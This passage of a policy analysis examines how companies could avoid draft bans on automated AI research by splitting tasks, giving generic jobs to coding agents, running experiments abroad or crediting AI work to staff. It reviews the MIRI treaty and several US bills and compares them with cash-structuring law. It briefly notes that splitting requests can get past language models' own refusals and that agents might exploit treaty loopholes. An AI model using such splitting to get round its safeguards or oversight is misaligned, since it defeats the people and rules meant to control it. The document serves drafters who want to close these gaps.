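# Evading bans on automated AI research: task splitting, general-purpose agents, foreign experiments and human credit

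## What a ban on automated AI research would forbid, and four ways around it

Automated AI research is research and engineering to improve AI systems, done largely by AI systems. The companies that build the most capable models already use their own models for much of this work, and leaders at two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have estimated that full automation could come by 2028. Several draft treaties and bills would ban the practice, limit it or require supervision.

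No ban on automated AI research is in force, but the drafts raise a practical problem for the people who would have to write the rule and check compliance. A company might get the result a ban is meant to prevent without doing anything the ban forbids. It could split the research into harmless-looking tasks, give a general coding agent a generic optimization job, run its experiments in a country outside the agreement, or credit the results of AI systems to people.

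### The research cycle

Work on an AI model follows a cycle. Someone has an idea, for instance that a model would learn faster if it were trained on easy texts before hard ones, and someone writes the code. The team then trains two small models, one with the change and one without, using the same amount of computing for each. They check whether the changed model makes fewer errors and whether the difference is bigger than chance would produce, then decide what to try next. Many ideas that do well in small experiments do less well in large ones, so the successful ideas need a bigger test, which starts the cycle again.

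*When AI builds itself*, a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training. Research covers choosing experiments, interpreting the results and picking the next idea.

Anthropic also tests each new model on a small version of the cycle. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks, so it repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading the multiple as a speedup of real training. Because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting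 code is, the comparisons between models and with the human are more informative than the multiple itself.

### Why progress continues when the number of chips is fixed

Algorithmic progress means developing methods that yield more capability from the same amount of computing. Suppose a company's chips can perform 10^25 FLOP in one training run (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer). A method that reaches the same capability with half the operations is worth as much to that company as a second set of chips. Savings multiply as long as they do not overlap. Three methods that each save 30 percent leave 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, of the original requirement, so the same chips can do the work of nearly three times as many.

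A treaty that only freezes the number of chips leaves this factor free to grow. That is the main reason why Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, treats chip controls and research restrictions as two pillars, neither of which would hold up a halt alone. (Better training data is a third source of progress, and a cap on chips does not stop that either.)

A chip cap would also slow the research, since experiments need chips, but less than one would hope. In a 2025 study that Scher cites, Barnett found that developers had produced around half of the innovations in two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight of Nvidia's H100 AI chips provide. Few private individuals own that much, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

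However, several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at small and large scale, so a developer who wants to push the frontier must eventually run larger experiments, which are easier to detect. How tightly computing power limits the overall pace of research is not publicly established, and published estimates differ.

The need for skilled people has been the other limit on AI research. Scher puts the number of researchers who matter for frontier AI at thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for a government to keep track of. But anyone with the chips and the model can copy an AI system that does the same work. This is why some of the drafts single out automation instead of covering all AI research.

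### Why governments and companies now discuss limits

The central claim of Anthropic's report, published on June 4, 2026, is that AI systems are taking over the work of carrying out AI development, while people still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. By May, Anthropic's own model was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. If AI systems took over the decisions too, one could design and develop its own successor, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement.

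Anthropic argues that AI systems can speed up research even if they never acquire good judgment about what to pursue, because each researcher can direct far more work than before, and the gains compound. An obvious objection is that choosing what to pursue is what counts, and that a system without research judgment is only a capable assistant. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between is incremental, as developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. The report describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls. In the second, which is where Anthropic thinks events are heading, AI systems do most of the work and humans still set the direction. In the third, the systems build their successors, and the supply of computing power determines how fast they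 progress.

Much of this rests on a company's account of its own staff and products. Outside evidence is more mixed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, finds empirical support that automation is advancing, but much less that it already speeds up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's benchmarking indicates a steeper trend since its Mythos models, but independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026.

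Anthropic would like the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing, and expects that it would do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It acknowledges that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that their inputs are general-purpose. General-purpose inputs make a ban easier to evade, because an inspector would find nothing unusual about chips and coding agents. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, adds that the company's analysis never mentions China, and he thinks a global pause is out of reach without China's participation.

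On July 28, 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures a day later, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and IFP later counted over 1,300. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers warn that AI progress could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that could let the world "pace" automated AI development, meaning deliberately control its speed.

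They do not ask for a pause now, or for any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei has since gone further on his own, urging companies in a September essay to slow the pace of frontier development (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*).

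It is still unclear what a rule on "pacing" would require. IFP calls the term vague and proposes thresholds. Regulators would specify which automated research activities pose severe risks, and companies that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move staff and computing to safer uses. As late as November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what the word meant or how to implement it. Nobody can enforce a rule until someone draws a line between permitted and forbidden research, and where that line falls determines how people can avoid the rule.

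All the legal texts are still proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found three serious bills on frontier AI in the US Congress on December 4. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would in effect let a federal agency ban fully automated AI research, though most of its measures would start only after 18 months. In September, Representative Ro Khanna was planning a bill against models that improve themselves, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). The most detailed treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict research that materially advances toward superintelligence, whether people or AI systems do it.

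### Secret breach and avoidance

Avoidance means reaching the forbidden result through steps that each comply with the wording of the rule. A company that runs forbidden experiments in a hidden data center is instead breaking the rule in secret. Tax lawyers make much the same distinction between avoidance and evasion.

Work on verification has mostly dealt with secret breaches. Scher considers three kinds of violator: a state with secret data centers, an established AI company that generally obeys the law, and rogue academics with few resources. Avoidance best suits the company. Its lawyers read the rule closely, it keeps records, and it may answer all of an inspector's questions truthfully. A whistleblower there might have nothing to report except the company's intention to get around the rule.

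One of Scher's proposals shows the difference. Researchers in high-risk organizations would register their plans with the authorities in advance. A violation discovered later would mean either that the authority had misclassified a plan or that someone had bypassed registration, which would itself be a flagrant offense. Avoidance depends on misclassification, since the authority sees every plan and each one looks permissible.

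Avoidance also weakens deterrence. Scher expects criminal penalties and social stigma to cut total effort on frontier AI research to perhaps 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Penalties and stigma work best on people who know they would be breaking the law, whereas a firm that practices avoidance believes its work is legal, or at least has a legal opinion that it is.

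Whether a route counts as lawful avoidance or a breach depends on the wording of the ban. Under the 2025 draft treaty, parties could not fund or host prohibited research, so a foreign laboratory that avoids a narrowly worded statute might clearly breach the treaty. A false statement to an inspector would normally turn any of the four routes into a breach.

### One company, four routes

Suppose a company that trains and sells language models wants a training method that costs half as much as its current one. Local law forbids AI systems from doing research that makes AI more capable, but people may still do such research, and anyone may use AI for ordinary programming. The company would openly break this law if it told a group of AI agents to propose changes to the training method, test them on small models, keep what works, and continue until the cost has halved.

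Task splitting would break that project into pieces. One agent would speed up a program that loads data, another would compare the accuracy of two numerical routines, and a third would fit a curve to a table of figures. An inspector who examined any one of these jobs would see routine software work or statistics. The new training method would emerge only when somebody combined the results, which may happen in a meeting.

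The company could also keep the project whole and describe it generically. It would ask a general-purpose coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and improves software of any kind with little supervision, to make a program faster without failing the program's tests. The program would be the company's training code, but to an outsider the job would look like one another firm gives the same agent for a database or a video game. Anthropic's speedup test has this form, so there is little doubt that current agents can do useful work on such an instruction. A law that covered only special "AI research systems" would not apply, because the company would be using a general-purpose agent.

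The third route is to run the experiments through a partner or subsidiary in a non-party, a state that has not joined the agreement. Inspectors at home check the declared chips, those whose location and use the company has reported, and find them serving customers as reported. The results sent back to the company are small, perhaps a page of description and some code. To an observer, the company appears to have adopted a technique from abroad, as companies often do.

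In the fourth case, AI agents run the research cycle inside the country and a staff member signs for the result. The file contains a named researcher, a hypothesis, a series of experiments and a conclusion. The team looks unusually productive, but that isn't an offense. The file need not contain an outright lie. One Anthropic employee described current practice as humans having the ideas while models implement, test and evaluate them much faster than before. The human contribution becomes nominal at some point between that arrangement and merely signing finished work, but the paperwork can look the same before and after that point.

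A ban has to define an activity, a territory and an actor. Task splitting and generic instructions get around the definition of the activity, foreign experiments get around the territorial limit, and human credit gets around the definition of the actor. These routes are easy to combine, since a foreign partner could use a general-purpose agent and a researcher at home could take credit for its findings.

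### The available evidence

The evidence on the four routes is all indirect. Draft treaties and bills show where the wording leaves room for evasion, and older laws show how people have complied with every clause while defeating the purpose. Records of how people use AI agents indicate which parts of the research cycle the agents can already perform, and measurements of computing needs indicate how small an experiment can be. Studies of authorship bear on how well credit tracks the work behind it, and assessments of verification bear on what an inspector might be able to see.

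*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that empirical information about automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies a ban would bind. This weakens the usage data in particular. A more basic limit on all of this evidence is that no ban is in force, so nobody has yet observed anyone evading one.

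## How draft treaties and bills word the prohibition

A prohibition must specify whom it binds, what it forbids and where it applies. Criminal prohibitions usually also require a state of mind, such as knowledge or intent. The current drafts differ on all of these points, and none matches the hypothetical law above, which bars AI systems from the research but lets people continue it. One draft treaty restricts the research, whoever does it. Two American bills target types of AI system, and another would only require companies to disclose how much of their research AI has done.

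### Restricted research in the MIRI treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that deals with research in two of its articles. *Article VIII* designates five kinds of work as restricted research:

- improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they would make models more capable or make it more efficient to develop, deploy or use AI
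- distributed or decentralized training methods, and methods suited to widely available or consumer hardware
- research into kinds of AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A training method that costs half as much falls under the first item. The rest of the list mostly protects the treaty's other controls. For example, if someone could train a strong model on gaming computers in a thousand homes, inspectors who count chips in data centers would miss it. The list includes work outside machine learning because limits designed for today's training methods may not suit a new approach. A note to the article cites AlphaGo, the 2016 Go-playing system, whose development does not fit neatly into the stages companies now use to build models.

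The treaty binds states. A party may not conduct banned research and must prevent any entity within its jurisdiction from conducting it, so the rule applies to companies and researchers through national law. The ban applies whether an employee or an AI agent had the idea. The article does not require any state of mind, since the test is whether the work "would improve" capabilities or efficiency.

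Those two words are hard to apply because researchers run experiments to find out whether something would improve a model. Suppose the company's agents test 200 changes to the training method and five of them help. It is unclear whether testing the other 195 was restricted research, and nobody could have picked out the five beforehand. A drafter could fix this by covering work that is intended or likely to improve models. Decentralized training and new kinds of AI do not have this problem, because the article restricts them by subject, which an inspector can recognize before the experiment starts.

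The article also covers much ordinary engineering. An engineer who fixes a slow data-loading program in the code behind a frontier model makes AI development more efficient, and so does a volunteer who speeds up a free mathematics library that frontier developers use. Read literally, the article would restrict the data-loading job itself, which makes task splitting less useful for evading the ban. Comparing two numerical routines or fitting a curve to a table of figures is harder to classify, because neither job improves anything until somebody uses the answer.

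### Controlled and banned research

To handle this breadth, the Research Controls division of the treaty's international agency, the ISIA, would classify every restricted activity as either controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and make it available to the division for review.

Article VIII does not specify whether any of the five categories is prohibited or only monitored, so it is unclear whether the company's project would be illegal. The text also has no exemption for trivial work within the restricted categories, so the repaired data loader would be at least controlled research. A developer that merges thousands of code changes a week would have to send the authorities a lot of paperwork.

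The division would also interpret the boundaries, answer questions from researchers and organizations, and modify the definitions when conditions change. This would let it close a loophole without waiting for a new treaty. But criminal law normally requires that people can know the rule in advance, so a changed definition would have little force against a company until countries adopted it in national law. Companies could also use the division's answers to evade the ban. A company that asks about the data loader, the numerical comparison and the curve in three separate letters might get three favorable replies. The division would need to require anyone who asks to disclose what the work is for.

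A further clause forbids parties to assist or share banned research, including by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The clause is broad, but it has two gaps for experiments abroad. First, it binds governments, so a company that pays a foreign laboratory breaches nothing until its own government has passed a matching law. Second, it covers only banned research. Parties have to monitor controlled research within their own jurisdiction, so a company that moves such work to a non-party avoids that monitoring without breaking any rule in the article.

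Under Article IX, each party would create or empower an enforcement agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, tells them which categories of research are restricted, and punishes violations. The drafters also suggest placing auditors in organizations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research.

The penalties in Article IX apply to conducting restricted research, which literally includes the controlled research that Article VIII allows. This is probably a drafting error, but someone would have to fix it before a court could apply the rule. The article also provides a secure channel for reporting inadvertent discoveries, which makes sense for a scientist who finds a better training method while working on something else. However, a company that tells a general-purpose coding agent to make a program faster could present almost anything the agent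 finds as inadvertent, and the article leaves unclear whether a report protects the finder from punishment. The only reference to an offender's state of mind is in a note, where the drafters suggest that parties might extend crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks to build superintelligence.

### Khanna's ban on models that improve themselves

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act comes closest of the American bills to banning automated AI research. Stan described it on September 29 from a summary Khanna shared with CNBC. It would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that, on their own, change their basic goals or the controls for containing them and shutting them down. Both bans would end once federal safeguards are in place and a new agency has approved.

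Whether a ban on self-improvement covers the company's project depends on how the ban defines the term. In the project, agents built on one model propose changes to a training method, and the company uses the method to train another model, so no model changes itself. A definition like Anthropic's, which describes a system building its own successor, might cover the project if the agents also made the decisions. A definition limited to a model that alters its own weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, would exclude nearly everything companies now do with AI in their research.

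The bill would also require licenses, which may matter more. The new agency would license the training and deployment of models, focusing on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A company that found a cheaper method by any of the four routes would still need a license to train a large model with it. The agency would not have to establish who or what had done the research. But the research would already be finished by then, and a method can fit on a page, so a company outside the agency's focus could use it. The independent auditors whom Khanna wants inside every frontier lab could step in earlier, if their mandate covered research as well as finished models.

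Stan lists criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and for people who knowingly deploy an unauthorized system, but none for automated research itself. If Congress added one and kept the word "knowingly", task splitting would become more attractive, because a programmer who has seen only the data loader does not know what the project is for.

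### The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence

On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence in the United States. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. Companies would also have to stop developing advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems.

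These definitions cover systems, and they seem not to restrict the research cycle as long as the models in it are small. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. Eight of them running at 40 percent of that speed would need about a century to reach 10^25 operations, and about half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed less capacity than those eight chips. The company could therefore run its project openly, with AI agents making every decision, and stay far below the threshold. Its only legal risk would be that a court might treat research meant for an advanced system as work on that system.

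The research would then weaken the pause. Suppose a model used to take 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train. With a method that needs half as much computing, the company can train an equally capable model with 0.9 × 10^25, which is under the limit. After another halving, models that once needed almost 4 × 10^25 also fall under it. A limit on computing stays equally strict only if somebody lowers it as methods improve, and automated research would make that necessary more often.

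The sponsors anticipated attempts to avoid the ban. Under an early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bill's rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the summary calls the corporate death penalty. However, circumventing a ban means getting what it forbids in another way, and this bill does not forbid small experiments on training methods. The clause would apply more plausibly to a company that trained its model at 0.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the limit. A prosecutor could call that circumvention, and the company would answer, as taxpayers have long argued to tax authorities, that staying under a limit is how one complies with it.

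According to the same summary, a system counts as superintelligent if it "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level capabilities across a broad range of tasks. This wording would stop a company from avoiding the ban by finishing everything except the last component. Press accounts of the bill as introduced give the definition without the quoted phrase.

Accounts also differ on a provision that could cover general-purpose coding agents. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", among them the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. In Stan's account, a system's ability to change its own functions is a warning sign for the department to watch for, which would not by itself prohibit anything. A ban on systems with this ability might outlaw the coding agents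 that much of the software industry now uses, because an agent that can edit any software can edit the program through which it runs. That would block the generic-instruction route, but it is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to it.

Under the rules Roll Call describes, companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The plans could show the department a whole project, making it harder for a company to split one up unnoticed. But companies use their own AI systems internally for AI research, often before the public has access, so final approval could come too late to affect that research.

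The bill has little chance for now. The Republican-controlled Congress has struggled to agree even on much milder AI rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A British bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Such a ban has the same limitation as the American one unless its definitions cover the research that comes before the system.

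### A bill that measures automated research

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), an unnumbered U.S. House discussion draft by Representative George Whitesides, would set a condition for the government and would not prohibit companies from doing anything. The director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could sign an agreement to test a frontier model before release only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far AI systems had been used in research on that model or in its development.

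The draft gives three examples of what the director could request: any measure of AI use that the developer already keeps, an estimate of the extent to which AI was used "without human review", and a description of how the developer made that estimate. The government's tests would also have to examine whether the model can do AI research autonomously. The Office of Rep. Whitesides names the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that would track the trend.

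This bill can use very broad terms because it prohibits nothing. It covers any use of "an artificial intelligence system" to "facilitate or conduct" research, which includes both special research tools and general coding agents. Splitting the work would do little to keep it out of the estimate, which concerns the model as a whole. The wording contains no territorial limit, and experiments by a foreign partner would count if they contributed to the model, though the developer may not have the partner's records.

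Human credit would still distort the figures. If AI agents made 1,000 changes to the training code and an employee approved 950 of them after a few seconds each, the company could report that 5 percent of the changes went without human review. The required description of the method might expose these quick approvals, but the draft does not define review. A developer can also avoid disclosure under the bill by declining to sign a testing agreement.

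### The texts against the four routes

The table shows how the wording of each text would apply to the company's project, first as an open research program and then under each of the four routes. The entries for Khanna's bill are based on the summary, and those for the Sanders–Casar bill are based on the sponsors' summary and the press accounts.

| Text | Open project | Task splitting | Generic instructions | Foreign experiments | Human credit |
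|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty, Article VIII | Restricted; the division decides whether that means banned or monitored | Restricts any part that would itself improve efficiency; unclear for the others | No escape, as the type of tool is irrelevant | Governments may not fund or host banned research; controlled research can leave | No escape, as the rule also covers human work |
| Khanna's bill | Depends on whether building a successor is self-improvement | No known rule for adding the parts together | Same doubt as for the open project | No known ban on work abroad; relies on agreements and export controls | A likely escape if the definition requires a model to act alone |
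| Sanders–Casar bill | Apparently lawful while the models are small | Unnecessary for small models; the circumvention clause might matter for large ones | Lawful, unless the agent itself has a banned characteristic | Ban applies in the United States; relies on agreements and export controls | Irrelevant, as the ban concerns systems and not their inventors |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Lawful; the developer discloses it on request | Counts toward the estimate for the whole model | Counts, as any AI system does | Counts in principle, if the developer has the records | Nominal review lowers the reported figure |

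The American bills have another weakness when experiments are run abroad. US courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Neither Khanna's summary nor the accounts of the Sanders–Casar bill mention a provision extending the ban abroad, although the final wording might include one.

### Rules that depend on AI acting alone

Several drafts make the rule depend on how little human involvement there is. Khanna's summary refers to changes that models make on their own, and Whitesides's bill refers to work done without human review. The SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would let an agency ban fully automated research.

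A company could evade each of these phrases in a slightly different way. If an employee writes the agents' instructions and accepts the final result, the company can argue that the agents did not act on their own. Somebody opening the file may be enough to count as human review. Research is no longer fully automated once a person performs any step, such as choosing which of three finished experiments to take further. All of this takes little work compared with the research itself, so the wording seems to encourage nominal human involvement.

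A judge could still refuse to accept a signature as review, and a legislature could require that the reviewer understood the work, had time to examine it and was free to reject it. But these requirements depend on what the reviewer was thinking and how they worked, which is harder to prove than whether they signed. The rule would also be unclear to honest companies. Where people have the ideas and models do everything else, even the staff may not know whether they are breaking it.

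A ban on all research that makes AI more capable removes the reason to credit people with an AI's work, because human research is also forbidden. Article VIII is such a ban, but its wording also covers routine programming and free software that thousands of people maintain. A government that enacted it would be regulating every human researcher in the field in order to restrict automated research.

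The class of controlled research makes that drawback easier to accept, but it could bring back the original problem. If the Research Controls division wanted to single out automation, the natural way would be to classify an improvement as controlled if people lead the work and as banned if AI systems do. Companies would then gain again by naming a person as the lead, even though the treaty's wording had not changed. To avoid this, the division would have to classify research by subject or scale, regardless of who did it.

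### Defining a ban by its outcome

Part of the Sanders–Casar definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Campaigners for a ban often go further and describe the target simply as AI that could lead to human extinction.

A legal objection to this is that if the law bans whatever causes a certain disaster, nobody can prove a violation until the disaster has happened, and after an extinction no court would exist to hear the case. The law would have to apply earlier, to the features of a system that make the disaster possible. Many safety laws work this way. Under European data protection law, for example, a regulator can fine a company for poor security even if no one has broken in.

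The objection applies only partly to the Sanders–Casar wording, which covers what a system is able to do and so could in principle apply before the system does it. But prosecutors would need to prove an ability that nobody can safely demonstrate, and the company's experts would dispute every indirect test.

Law often works well enough with vague terms. Courts, for example, distinguish murder from manslaughter without a numerical threshold. The lawyer's objection to vague terms in a ban on superintelligence is that a single wrong decision might be final, whereas society survives a wrong verdict in a homicide case. Vague terms also let companies plan around a ban, much as multinationals avoid most of a tax while complying with the letter of the code. Avoiding 80 percent of a ban on superintelligence would defeat it, while a tax avoided to the same extent still raises some money.

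The American drafts of 2026 include prison terms of 20 years and the corporate death penalty, though Congress may not adopt them. The drafts do not support another prediction by critics of outcome definitions, that a ban on AI will end up as a product-safety rule like the European Union's AI Act, with fines that companies can treat as a business expense.

The proposed cure is to ban precursors, such as the ability of a system to copy itself to other machines or to gather resources without help, and to define them as precisely as nuclear inspectors define their quantities. The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around amounts such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, because it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb from that much. (The analogy is looser than it sounds. The figure is a goal for detecting diversion, and a country may lawfully hold tonnes of plutonium under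 inspection.)

A precise threshold may be set at the wrong level. Physicists could calculate how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows the corresponding quantity for superintelligence. A precise list can also fail to serve the law's purpose. The 1994 US ban on assault weapons identified many rifles by model and by features such as a folding stock, but left hunting rifles of equal or greater power on sale.

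Some supporters of a ban would begin with a rule that is deliberately too broad and narrow it as knowledge improves. Others would list forbidden acts and also forbid any new way to reach the same result. Vague wording has some use, since a company that does not know exactly what is forbidden may avoid borderline work. But this only works if the authority is willing to punish companies for violating the spirit of the rule, and it leaves honest companies with a good deal of uncertainty.

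The objection arguably applies more to slogans than to drafts, since most worked-out proposals already use some measurable stand-in, such as the 10^25 operations in the Sanders–Casar bill. But a milder version of the timing problem remains in Article VIII. Its main category depends on whether research would improve a model, which a company learns only when it finishes the experiment. The law can still punish the company then, as it could not under a rule that applied only after extinction, but the company already has the method.

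### Thresholds for risky activities

IFP would set its thresholds for "pacing" on particular automated research activities, rather than define the final outcome or the whole field of research. Companies that cross a threshold would have incentives to pull back.

This allows a rule that disregards human signatures. It could, for instance, cover any system that proposes changes to a training method, tests them on models and uses the results to choose the next changes. Who signed the report does not affect whether such a loop ran or how much computing it used. The computing threshold is necessary because the description also fits old and harmless practices. Developers have long let simple programs try hundreds of settings, such as how fast a model should learn, and keep the best one.

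The choice of unit then determines how easy the rule is to avoid. If the limit were 10^21 operations per project, a company could legally run ten projects of 9 × 10^20 operations each, for a total of nine times the per-project limit. A yearly limit for the company and everyone it pays would be harder to avoid, but it would also cover contractors who don't know what their client is doing. A limit on the share of research that AI performs would need figures like those in Whitesides's bill, and would raise the same doubts about what counts as human review.

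Because IFP relies on incentives, a company that doesn't comply would only forgo a benefit, so it has less reason to look for loopholes in the wording than one whose executives could go to prison. But a company that expects a decisive lead from automated research may decline the benefit and openly continue above the threshold.

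## Splitting a project into permitted tasks, and how other laws have dealt with it

A company can stay under a per-project limit by running more projects. A ban that inspectors apply to one task at a time has a similar weakness, because whether a task is AI research often depends on how the rest of the project uses it, and an inspector who looks only at the task cannot know that.

### Why checking each task is not enough

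In the curve-fitting job from the hypothetical company's project, a coding agent gets a table with two columns of numbers and returns the curve that fits them best. Suppose 1,000 firms order such a job on the same day. For 999 of them, the numbers are sales figures, drug doses or river levels. For the company, they are the error rates of small language models trained with different amounts of computing. If the columns have no labels, even a very skilled inspector couldn't pick out the company's job, because the difference lies in how the answer is used. The inspector would have to either stop 999 harmless projects or let the restricted one go ahead.

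Most real tasks carry more context than this. An inspector who reads the code around a slow data loader can usually tell that it feeds text to a language model. A company that removed such clues would make the work harder for its own agents, which use the same context to decide what to do. So the argument is strongest for small, generic jobs.

Experiments suggest that task splitting can also get around language models' own safeguards, since a model that refuses a harmful request may still answer separate questions that together provide much the same help. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy agents that refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty, partly because agents might otherwise exploit loopholes in it. Such a treaty could, among other things, limit uncontrollably rapid automated AI research. Task splitting limits this proposal too, because an agent that might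 well refuse the company's project as a whole would have no reason to refuse if it received only the table of figures.

### The parts of a project that stay whole

Splitting has a limit, because somebody must know the whole plan, combine the results and test the combination. Suppose, as before, that agents try 200 changes to a training method and five of them help. Testing those five separately doesn't show whether their savings overlap. The company doesn't have to try all 26 combinations of two or more changes, but it has to train at least one model with several of them and compare it with a model without them. That experiment is clearly recognizable as AI research, and the company couldn't pass it off as other work such as sales forecasting.

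Planning is also hard to divide. In research, today's results determine what to try tomorrow, so the results have to keep coming back to one place. Nobody could keep track of hundreds of tasks a day from memory, so the plan will exist as a document, a database or the instructions of an AI agent that coordinates the others. The finished pieces are combined in a code repository, which normally keeps a history of who changed what and when. The company could destroy these records, but if the law required it to keep them, destroying them would be a clear breach even if splitting the project had been lawful.

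An authority can use this evidence only if it has the right to see it. If a company spreads its tasks over three suppliers of coding agents, each supplier sees about a third of them, and only the company sees them all. A rule against splitting would therefore have to apply to whoever holds the overall plan. Lawmakers in several other fields reached a similar conclusion, usually after a rule about the individual parts had failed.

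### Cash deposits and the $10,000 report

The best-documented case is American cash reporting. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the Treasury require reports on cash transactions, and in 1972 the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000. A report today includes the customer's name, address, occupation and Social Security number, according to the Ninth Circuit in *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026).

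Suppose a woman deposits $27,000 in cash in three parts of $9,000, at three branches of one bank on the same day. The split does not avoid a report. Under FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, all domestic branches count as one bank. The bank must treat same-day transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 into a personal account and later that day $6,000 into an employer's account. The bank adds these up to $11,000 and files a report, whatever the customer's reasons.

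If she instead goes to three different banks, or to one bank on three different days, no bank has more than $10,000 to report for any one day, so adding up each day's transactions no longer triggers a report. Congress filled this gap in 1986 with an offense that depends on purpose. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, forbids anyone to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement, to attempt this or to help someone else do it. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

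Suppose instead that the woman owns a shop that takes in $9,000 a day, and she banks the money every evening. Her three deposits look the same as in the first case, but they are legal. The two cases differ only in her purpose, so prosecutors have to prove what it was.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what prosecutors had to prove beyond the fact that a defendant had split up cash transactions to avoid reporting requirements. Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official explained that the casino had to report large cash payments but could accept a cashier's check. The casino then provided a limousine and an employee to accompany him, and he went from bank to bank buying checks for less than $10,000 each. Ratzlaf admitted that he did this to keep the banks from reporting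 the transactions.

The Court nevertheless reversed his conviction by five votes to four. The penalty clause then covered only people "willfully violating" the law, and the majority read this to require proof that Ratzlaf knew splitting was itself illegal. Justice Ginsburg pointed out that people split transactions for all sorts of reasons, giving the example of a shopkeeper who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she fears a tax audit. Ginsburg also cited an 1873 case about a two-cent stamp duty on checks of $20 or more, in which the Court had said that someone who paid a $20 debt with two $10 checks was within his rights. Justice Blackmun replied in dissent that anyone who splits cash transactions to avoid a report knows, by definition, that the law regulates cash, and so has had fair warning.

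Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not gathered evidence that the suspects knew the law on splitting. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, a guide for prosecutors, Congress then removed the willfulness requirement, effective September 23, 1994. Since then, prosecutors have only had to prove that the person acted to evade the reporting requirement.

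The 1873 case shows that if a ban on automated AI research sets a limit but doesn't mention splitting, a court may well regard splitting as legal. The dispute in Ratzlaf's case bears on the word "knowingly" in Khanna's planned bill. A rule modeled on the 1994 version of section 5324 would apply to the manager who divided the project to get around the ban, even if the manager thought this was allowed, but not to the programmer who knew only about the data loader. That seems about right, but the case would depend on evidence of what the manager intended.

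### Tax law and the combined transaction

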